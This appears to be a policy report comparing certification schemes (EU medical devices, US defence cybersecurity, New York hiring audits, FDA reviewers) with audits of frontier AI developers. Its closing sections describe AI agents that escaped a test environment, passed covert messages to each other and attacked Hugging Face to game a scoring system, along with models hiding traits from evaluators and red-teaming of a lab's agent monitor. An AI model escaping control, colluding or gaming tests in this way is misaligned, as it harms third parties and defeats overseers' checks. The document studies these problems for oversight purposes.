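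Until 2021, notified bodies certified medical devices under directives from the 1990s. The system lost credibility after the French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) lists weak supervision of notified bodies among the problems behind such scandals. The MDR, which the EU adopted in 2017, demanded more clinical evidence from manufacturers and made every notified body apply for designation again.

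The number of bodies then fell sharply. About 80 had once held designations under the main directive, according to AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details*, a trade analysis. Some had probably left before 2017, because the EU tightened its rules for notified bodies in 2013. Bodies could apply under the MDR from November 2017, but the first designations came only in 2019. RAPS's *EC 3 more notified bodies to be designated soon* (2020) reported that in early 2020, a few months before the MDR was due to apply, nine bodies had been designated under it, compared with 49 still working under the old rules. The EU then postponed the MDR by a year, officially because of the pandemic.

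Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) shows the slow recovery. The table gives running totals of applications and certificates for Team-NB's members, which made up most of the designated bodies every year.

| End of year | Designated bodies | Applications received | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
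| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

It therefore took about seven years after the law was adopted to get back to roughly 50 bodies. Of the 51 bodies designated by October 2025, 45 had already held a designation under the directives. The Lyon company has never been a notified body, so it has little reason to expect to be quicker.

The average designation had taken 842 days by December 2021 and 1,041 days by late 2025, even though the European Commission found that the process was getting faster and that the latest body had needed 745 days. The average probably rose because the early figure left out slower applicants that had not yet finished. If one body takes 700 days and another takes 1,600, the average is 700 days after two years and 1,150 after five. The first figures for AI designations will probably be too low for the same reason.

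Much of the delay arose after the inspectors' visit. A team of national and EU experts inspects each applicant, which then has to correct the faults they find. Most of these faults concerned the applicant's procedures and resources. Checking the corrections on site took a median of 245 days, and the national authority's final decision took another 197 days after the team gave its opinion. Widening a body's scope was also slow, because it meant repeating the whole procedure. By 2025, authorities had completed three of the nine requests to do so.

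Manufacturers could keep selling devices with old certificates only until 26 May 2024. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) reports that 21,376 certificates would expire between January 2023 and that date. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the MDR and issued 1,990 certificates. At that rate, they expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline, so hospitals might have lost access to thousands of devices.

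In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to December 2027 for higher-risk devices and December 2028 for the rest. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by 26 September, according to DLA Piper's *Extended transition period gives medical device industry extra time to comply*. These intermediate deadlines seem to have worked. Notified bodies received about 5,600 applications between the end of February and the end of June 2024, more than in any other four-month period on record, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). They had issued 8,900 certificates by the end of June, more than forecast but far fewer than the original deadline would have required.

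There was a shortage of assessors in 2022, but legislators also blamed manufacturers. The recitals to the extension, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)10* (2023), cite both insufficient capacity at notified bodies and the many manufacturers, especially small ones, that were not ready to show compliance.

Later data point more towards manufacturers as a cause of delay. In February 2026, 38 of the 52 notified bodies said that no more than half of the applications they received were complete. Half of the bodies that issue certificates covering both a product and its maker's quality system said these usually took 13 to 18 months, and nearly a third said 19 to 24. The European Commission attributes this time almost equally to manufacturers and notified bodies. Lack of resources made up only about 6% of the reasons notified bodies gave for refusing applications. This figure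 is weak evidence, because an overworked body can leave an application waiting instead of refusing it.

Subtracting certificates from applications also overstates the queue. By February 2026 manufacturers had filed about 32,900 applications and received about 18,000 certificates, but 9,724 of the applications were for changes to existing certificates, and others had been refused or withdrawn.

The number of bodies is also a poor measure of capacity, because bodies differ in size and scope. Half of Team-NB's members have 22 or fewer full-time assessors, and two members have each issued more than 1,000 certificates while 33 have issued fewer than 300. In mid-2024, 48 of the 49 designated bodies could assess medical software such as the X-ray tool, but only four could assess radioactive implants.

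By 2026 the problem had reversed. Team-NB's director, Françoise Schlemmer, said that notified bodies had expanded their staff by about 10% a year and doubled their number of auditors (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision*). Then the Commission proposed looser rules, with fewer audits and no expiry dates for certificates, and manufacturers began to delay their applications. The number of assessors employed by Team-NB's members fell by 8% in 2025, and the number of outside contractors fell by 21%. Schlemmer warned that some smaller bodies could go bankrupt. Team-NB has an interest in keeping audits frequent, but its staffing figures support the warning. A body that spends several years training assessors needs some assurance that the law will still require their work when they are ready.

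### The AI Act's postponed duties

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and in August 2027 for AI in products, such as the X-ray tool. The 2026 amendments delayed the first date by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by a year, to August 2028.

Notified bodies had warned about capacity before this happened. In October 2025, as Taylor reported, Team-NB told the Commission that the Act's staffing rules could force notified bodies to hire many more specialists if officials made the qualification requirements too detailed. It suggested relying on existing designations and asked officials to consider compensating them for the extra cost. In May 2026 Team-NB added that national designation procedures might not start until early 2027, and complained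 that governments had left almost two years "largely unused".

Experience with medical devices makes this a serious warning. Suppose the Lyon company applies on 1 February 2027. If it waits 745 days, like the most recent medical-device body, it will get its designation in February 2029, six months after the duties for AI in products begin. If it waits the medical-device average of 1,041 days, it will get it in December 2029. To be ready by August 2028, the X-ray company has to sign an agreement with a notified body by July 2027 if certification takes 13 months, or by February 2027 if it takes 18.

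Designation may be faster under the AI Act than it was under the MDR, because the new unified designation procedure lets existing notified bodies reuse documents and the Act itself does not require a visit by a team of national and EU experts. But these changes may save less time than expected, since national authorities and applicants were responsible for the two longest steps under the MDR.

The AI Act also has a gentler transition for products already on sale. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a company that has lawfully sold a type of high-risk system before the cut-off date can keep selling that type without new certification as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Under the MDR, by contrast, thousands of certificates were due to expire within a few months of each other. The rush for certification should therefore be smaller for AI, though companies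 that frequently retrain their models may benefit less from the AI Act's transition rule.

According to the recitals, legislators postponed the duties because standards and guidance were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities and procedures for conformity assessment. The recitals do not list a lack of assessors as a cause.

According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. The first standard took legal effect in October 2026, more than three years after the request.

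The scope of the postponement also suggests that a shortage of assessors was not the main problem. Most stand-alone high-risk systems need no outside assessor, so a shortage of notified bodies could not have stopped their makers from complying, yet legislators postponed the duties for those systems. But a lack of standards affects a company that assesses its own hiring software as much as one that needs an outside assessor.

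There may still be too few assessors. A notified body cannot apply until its country has an authority to receive the application, and it has little reason to hire AI specialists before then. A shortage could therefore stay hidden until the authorities are working, leaving little time to correct it. The postponement is good evidence that governments and standards bodies were late, but weak evidence of how many assessors Europe will lack in 2028.

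### Cybersecurity certification for US defence contractors

The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information. At Level 2, contractors must meet 110 security requirements, and many need a certificate from an approved assessment company. In November 2020, the department contracted with a private body, now called the Cyber AB, to approve these companies. The department redesigned the programme a year later and began putting the programme's requirements into contracts in November 2025, five years after the agreement.

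An assessment company must meet 12 requirements before it can start, according to DoD OIG (2025), the Defense Department's inspector general. The legal analysis *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* explains that the inspector general found weaknesses in how the department carried out the approval process, and recommended a quality check to ensure that every company had met all 12. The number of approved companies can therefore overstate the number that are fully qualified.

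There are two opposing accounts of the programme. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, described a severe shortage of assessors. It counted 83 assessment companies for an estimated 118,000 contractors. Only 431 certificates had been issued, and assessors were booked six to nine months ahead. Each assessor would have to complete about 118 assessments a month to finish before the next phase, due on 10 November 2026.

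Others say that assessors are waiting for customers. By March 2026 there were 103 assessment companies, according to Secureframe's *CMMC Ecosystem by the Numbers* (2026). ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* estimated that they could have issued 1,496 certificates in February 2026 but issued only 125, about 8% of their capacity, because contractors were not ready. They issued a record 279 in June, bringing the total to 1,717, according to Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026). ISI and Summit 7 sell services to contractors, so both companies benefit from telling contractors to prepare sooner.

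Both accounts can be right, because there were too many assessors for the contractors that were ready in 2026, but far too few for all contractors to meet a single deadline. If 80,000 contractors eventually need a certificate, as Secureframe expects, about 2% had one by the end of June. At June's rate, certifying the rest would take 23 years. If assessors can issue 1,496 certificates a month, it would take a little over four years. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* (2026) points out that the department never planned to move that fast. It did not expect to reach 2,600 certificates until the end of 2027, though Summit 7 thought the programme would reach that total a year early.

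The department paused the November 2026 phase while a task force reviewed the costs to small businesses, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*. Existing security requirements remain in force, and assessors continue to work. But the pause reduces the pressure on contractors to prepare, and an assessment company that hired for November may have to pay staff it does not yet need. As in Europe, the companies that prepared early bear much of the cost of a late rule change.

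### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, did much less to define who could carry out assessments. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcement in July 2023.

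The auditor mainly compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The employer must publish this number, but the law sets no minimum. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The rules require no qualification, accreditation or registration, so there is no official count of auditors and no way to measure a shortage.

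For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or carry great weight in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the missing audits are not proof that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer whose audit shows a poor impact ratio also has a reason to reconsider whether the law applies to it, since publishing the audit could help someone sue.

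The city relied largely on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. That is unsurprising, because rejected applicants rarely know that an algorithm was involved. The department had checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and operators misdirected most of them.

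Employers in New York did not have to queue for audits, but only because so few asked for one. A law requiring audits creates little work for auditors if employers can decide that it does not apply to them and nobody checks. Without that work, audit firms have little reason to train staff.

### Outside review of medical devices at the FDA

By contrast, the FDA had a clear definition of outside reviewers and strong powers, but for years it did not rely on their work. In 1996 it began a pilot that let manufacturers of some lower-risk devices pay an approved organisation to review their applications, and Congress wrote the programme into law in 1997. The reviewer makes a recommendation, and the FDA makes the final decision, normally within 30 days.

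FDA staff often reviewed applications again after outside reviewers had finished. In its 2017 user-fee agreement with industry, more than 20 years after the pilot began, the agency promised to eliminate this "routine re-review" because it was so common. In 2020 it issued new guidance on how it would approve and train outside reviewers, so that it could rely on them more.

The FDA loses most of the benefit of outside review when its staff repeat the work. Suppose they need 40 hours to review an application themselves. If they spend 30 hours rechecking each outside review, they save only ten. If they instead recheck a random fifth of outside reviews in full, as the colleges in Gujarat did with pollution readings, they spend an average of eight hours per application and save 32. Manufacturers also have little reason to pay an outside reviewer if the FDA may redo the review, and the programme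 has handled only a small share of applications.

The FDA was understandably cautious, since it would take the blame if it cleared a dangerous device on a reviewer's poor recommendation. But the programme shows that approving outside reviewers adds little capacity until the authority trusts them enough to stop repeating their work.

### Why some schemes grew faster than others

CMMC approved assessors faster than the MDR did. It went from 83 to 103 assessment companies within months, whereas Europe designated 18 notified bodies in the three years after applications opened. This is partly because the work is narrower. A CMMC assessor checks a fixed list of 110 requirements, while a notified body may have to judge whether clinical evidence justifies a new kind of implant. CMMC also seems to have checked its assessors less thoroughly, so it may have gained some of its speed by accepting lower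 quality.

Reliable demand also helped build capacity. European notified bodies hired steadily while manufacturers had to replace their old certificates, and cut staff once looser rules seemed likely. The conditional deadlines of 2024 did more to bring in applications than the distant final deadline had. Governments could set similar deadlines for AI, for example by requiring companies to book an assessment a year before they need the certificate.

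The companies being assessed can be the slowest part of the process. Incomplete files have delayed European device certificates for years, and unready contractors appear to have left CMMC assessors idle. Training more assessors would not solve either problem. Publishing clear requirements early would help both companies and assessors, which is why the delay in AI standards matters.

A government that starts a demanding new scheme should probably expect building assessment capacity to take five to seven years. CMMC took five years from first contract to first requirement, and the MDR took seven years to restore its number of notified bodies. These figures are a rough guide, because the pandemic slowed the MDR and a redesign delayed CMMC. Too few companies used the New York law or the FDA programme for either to provide a useful estimate.

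All five schemes also dealt with products or practices that assessors already knew how to examine, at least in outline. The figures mostly measure how many certificates assessors issued, not how many dangerous products they stopped. Eight years after the EU adopted the MDR, the European Commission still found it difficult to judge whether the stricter demands for clinical evidence had made devices safer.

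## What does overseeing frontier AI require that product certification does not?

A notified body assessing the X-ray tool can make several assumptions, none of which hold for frontier AI. The tool has one use, and the version under test is the one hospitals will buy. Radiologists know how such tools fail and accept the miss rate as a measure. The tool cannot hurt a patient before a hospital uses it.

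### Five assumptions that fail

Product certification starts from a defined use. Six outside reviewers found that the safety case Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro did not clearly define one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. DeepMind used this one to argue that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the safety case covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition before they could judge the argument.

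Second, product certification assumes a stable version of the product. The X-ray company's retraining plan can keep the tool within known limits, such as one type of image and a maximum miss rate. A frontier developer can change how its product behaves without retraining the model, for instance by adding a tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' questions to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and note that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new assessment.

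Assessors of medical devices also have decades of reports about how devices fail. Google DeepMind had to identify hazards by reasoning instead. It assumed in its safety case that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops anyone less skilled. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The safety case was about deliberate sabotage, so accidents do not refute it directly, but a misaligned model with the same permissions could presumably release the same kind of faulty change.

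Frontier AI has no accepted equivalent of the miss rate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of frontier developers, acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. For example, a hacking exercise may measure real offensive ability or only skill at solving puzzles. Two careful laboratories could disagree about how dangerous the same model is because they chose different exercises.

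Finally, a frontier model can cause harm before anyone buys it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in did not trigger California's duty to report serious incidents, because that duty covers catastrophic risk only when it comes from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. An assessor who arrived just before release, as a product certifier does, would have arrived after the break-in.

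### Auditing the whole company

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed audits that examine the developer as a whole. These would cover four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse:** someone uses the model for cyberattacks, weapons development or fraud.
- **Unintended system behaviour:** an agent permanently deletes important files, for example, or a model resists human control.
- **Information security:** an intruder steals customers' data or the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or sabotages the system.
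- **Emergent social phenomena:** users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or its replies encourage self-harm.

For each category, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry.

Brundage and colleagues compared their list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The list covered every entry that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is a reasonable check against known problems, but past incidents cannot show whether the list covers new ones. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out slower effects on society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

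The case for examining the whole company is that an accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the developer. One cause is configuration drift, and another is that developers run many systems at once. Auditors might approve a well-guarded public chatbot and never see an internal version with wider permissions. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out in small steps when it works as an agent. A company may also secure its public service but not the servers that store its model weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors tested.

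Auditors would therefore study the company's models, computing hardware and governance together. They can use hardware records to find models that the company did not disclose. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips all year, a total of 876 million chip-hours, and its records account for 95% of that time. The remaining 44 million or so chip-hours could be idle time and poor bookkeeping, or could have been used for a large model that the auditors never saw. The governance review resembles management-system certification, but these auditors would also test the models.

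### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they can give. At the lowest AI Assurance Level (AAL), auditors rely heavily on the company's own statements, while at the highest they assume the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Time and access | Trust placed in the company | What auditors can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model through an ordinary interface, its written reasoning, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | They take most of its statements at face value | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
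| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least; some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, decision and incident records, interviews across departments | They assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; the full internals of every model, training data, safety-related internal messages, continuous monitoring | They assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs |
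| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records of all computing, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Almost none; they assume only that nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that it tested a model for three weeks and found no evidence that the model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. AAL-4 is meant for the highest stakes, such as checking whether the United States and China were both keeping an agreement on AI safety.

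Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable when they wrote, and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judged AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and AAL-4 "infeasible", but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

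Many of the co-authors would benefit from demand for such audits because they work for organisations that could carry them out. That gives them a reason to exaggerate what audits can do, which makes their doubts about the two highest levels more credible. If lawmakers require an "independent audit" without specifying a level, a developer could comply by hiring an auditor that believes most of what the developer says.

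Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises the proposal for combining the job of producing facts, for example by attacking a model's safeguards, with the job of judging whether a body of evidence supports a conclusion. Buck thinks these need different skills and sees little benefit in having one organisation do both. The proposal partly meets this objection, since a lead auditor could subcontract the testing. The distinction is still useful for planning, because analysing evidence can be much cheaper than producing it. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months and needed little contact with the company.

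### Access and secrecy

Above AAL-1, auditors need information that developers rarely show to outsiders. They need to test a version of the model without its safeguards to learn what could happen if the safeguards failed. They also need training records to help check how the company built the model, and interviews with staff to find out whether they follow the written procedures. Finally, auditors need to know which unreleased models employees use and what those models have permission to do.

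The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was much more limited. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

How much access auditors need depends on what they are trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues trained small detection programs, called probes, for three audit tasks. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and how much access it had to the model's internals. In the task of measuring whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger probe helped most, and access to the internals added little.

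The second task was to detect whether a developer had reported the model's answer to a different question, and it required access to more than the classifier's final answers. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random false case as more suspicious than a random honest one. Probes given only the final answers scored about 0.5, the same as guessing, however many answers they were given.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no access to the internals, 0.92 with only 100 conversations and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. Further layers added very little on average. For this task, a developer could therefore show auditors one layer and keep the rest of the model secret. However, the best mix of access and data varied between models, so a rule based on one model might not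 suit another.

Developers want to keep access narrow. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, and checking their security before sharing anything sensitive. The concern is reasonable because thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. They suggest that auditors work at the developer's offices, on monitored computers or in a "clean room", an isolated environment for studying confidential data.

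The auditor and the developer must each be able to keep secrets from the other, since a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model on them. Secure hardware can let the auditor test a model without revealing either side's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

A company could also let only its internal auditors see the most sensitive evidence and give outside specialists validated answers to their questions. Gomez, Buick and colleagues discuss this option in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). This approach exposes fewer secrets, but the outside specialists have to trust the company's employees.

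Some developers may refuse access altogether. A notified body can then refuse the certificate, but a frontier auditor may have no such power. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses without adequate justification. Buck describes a drawback of this approach. The website AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. But if assessors make their best guess instead, companies with bad practices gain by staying silent. A report could reduce both problems by stating separately what the auditors found and what the company refused to show them.

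### Can behavioural tests support the claims that laws rely on?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that better testing cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and cannot cause a catastrophe, although laws increasingly call for evidence of all three. Assessors mostly gather this evidence by giving the model tasks and observing what it does. But a model that hides a trait during the test produces the same record as a model without the trait, so the record cannot show that the trait is absent. Recent models often recognise when someone is testing them. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work well for measuring bias or showing that a model has an ability.

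*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. A model can respond to a difference only if it detects it, but it may also detect a difference and ignore it. If a model correctly sorts hundreds of examples of working and broken attack code, it can almost certainly tell them apart. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may be imitating a weaker model. Tests can therefore establish a minimum level of ability but not a maximum, unless the model cooperates. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that passing a finite set of tests does not identify a model's underlying aims if the model adapts to the test setting.

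The proof is about what is possible in principle. It allows for a model that knows what its evaluator can perceive and imitates a weaker model perfectly. A real model might be inconsistent, and a more perceptive evaluator could then catch it. Tests may therefore still detect concealment, but a clean record cannot rule it out.

One objection is that the laws demand less than Seth and Sankarapu suggest. They checked only four of the 21 laws, guidelines and other documents in their inventory against the original texts. One of their main examples, California's SB 53, requires developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risk, which is easier than proving that the risk is absent. They concede that a developer can comply with SB 53 even if the underlying claim remains unverified. The objection is largely right about the word "demands" in their title, but the public may still take compliance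 as proof of safety.

Regulators already accept test results and safety cases for aircraft and medical devices, though these never give complete certainty. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish these products from AI because engineers understand how they fail, and physics and chemistry limit what they can do. An aircraft wing also bends the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, so a sample of tests is a fair guide to later flights. Tests may not be a fair guide to how an AI model will act in use if it behaves differently under test.

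The most promising response is to look inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a developer supports a specific claim, such as that its model refuses to help make biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence. First, a probe would detect signals related to the claim, and would need a score of at least 0.95 on cases it had not seen. Second, researchers would replace parts of the model's internal activity to see which parts cause the refusal. Third, they would compare the model before and after safety training. An independent assessor would repeat the work on secure hardware and publish the result either way.

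In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high for routine monitoring. If 100 answers in a million were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, and someone would have to check every flagged answer.

The results from Goyal and colleagues are less encouraging. With the most data and full access, their probes scored an average of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, far below the pilot's minimum. For one kind of lie, two of the models' probes did no better than guessing. Better probes might score higher, but Mahran shows that a probe, like any other observer, cannot prove that a model is in a harmless internal state if it cannot distinguish that state from a harmful one. Seth and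 Sankarapu recognise the risk of replacing one weak form of assurance with another. If their pilot fails, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

Overseers could also ask whether the safeguards around a model would contain it even if it were hostile. This approach, called AI control, focuses on things people can inspect, such as permissions, monitoring and shutdown procedures. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control limits risk only while the safeguards hold and shows nothing about the model itself. An overseer who mainly wants to prevent harm may accept this limitation. But safeguards that would contain one model may fail against a more capable one, and behavioural tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

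An assessor can therefore certify that a model passed certain tests and that certain safeguards were in place, but nobody can yet honestly certify that a frontier model has no hidden objectives.

### Certificates that last years and models that last months

Gomez and colleagues, citing data from 2024, put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days. A certificate for an AI product under the AI Act can last five years, enough time for 16 releases. Certifying a medical device often takes 13 to 18 months, and at that pace at least three newer models could appear before the first was certified. Annual audits would catch only about one release in three. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, but an eight-week review would still take about half of the time between releases.

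Audit findings about a model's dangerous abilities and refusals go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Access controls and monitoring systems change more slowly, and decision-making procedures more slowly still. Brundage and colleagues would therefore examine governance once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automatic monitoring for things that can change daily. For example, software could check whether customers are using the version the auditors tested, and alert the auditors if the developer changes a filter.

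Gomez and colleagues warn auditors against relying on governance reviews alone. Doing so may be tempting because governance takes the fewest resources to examine and the findings stay valid longest. The credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures, but it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers used them in 2017. A sound release procedure is similarly weak evidence if nobody has recently tested the safeguards it depends on.

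Continuous monitoring also lets auditors revise a conclusion when the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. Suppose auditors conclude on 1 March that a model cannot reliably help with cyberattacks as long as it has no internet access. If the developer gives it internet access on 20 March, the auditors would suspend or downgrade the conclusion that day instead of waiting for the next annual audit.

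It is hard to decide which changes matter. If a developer changes its settings 200 times a year and 2% of the changes affect safety, four changes a year should invalidate a safety conclusion. Suspending the conclusion after every change would catch all four but cause 196 false alarms, and customers would soon ignore the suspensions. Suspending it only after proof of harm would be too late. Auditors and developers would have to agree in advance on which changes count, and test whether the monitoring detects them.

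## Who assesses frontier developers now, and under what laws?

Auditors can notice a loosened filter or a new permission only if they can see inside the company, and until 2026 outside evaluators almost never had that access. They usually tested a version of the model through an external interface before its release (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). In 2026 some evaluators gained more access, mostly because developers invited them. Illinois has passed the first US state law that requires an outside audit, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

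### Public institutes and private evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work within NIST. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs fees from developers. But both have relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, and a developer that disliked the results could let its agreement lapse.

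The European Commission's AI Office can compel developers to cooperate. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many worked on other parts of the AI Act or on promoting AI in Europe.

Among private evaluators, METR has published the most detailed accounts of what it was allowed to see. It is a US non-profit that studies what AI agents can do and whether they might escape human control. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research focuses on scheming and SecureBio on biological risks. Consultancies such as Accenture have also entered the field.

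Even METR's assessments vary greatly in depth. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did too well for METR to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic.

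METR had more access in an exercise a few months earlier. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In March, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The June test could not have found them, because the monitoring system is not part of the model.

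### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders had a harder job after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI invited in two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, who published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a given flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

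Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags. But they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the flags, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but a report written then would have been much less reliable. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the selection was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit it provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from agents that had used the message board. Until then, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects,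 but it was an agent's name. They also looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and from this estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

Nobody could have read all this material. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that language models process). If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one transcript would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 80 working years.

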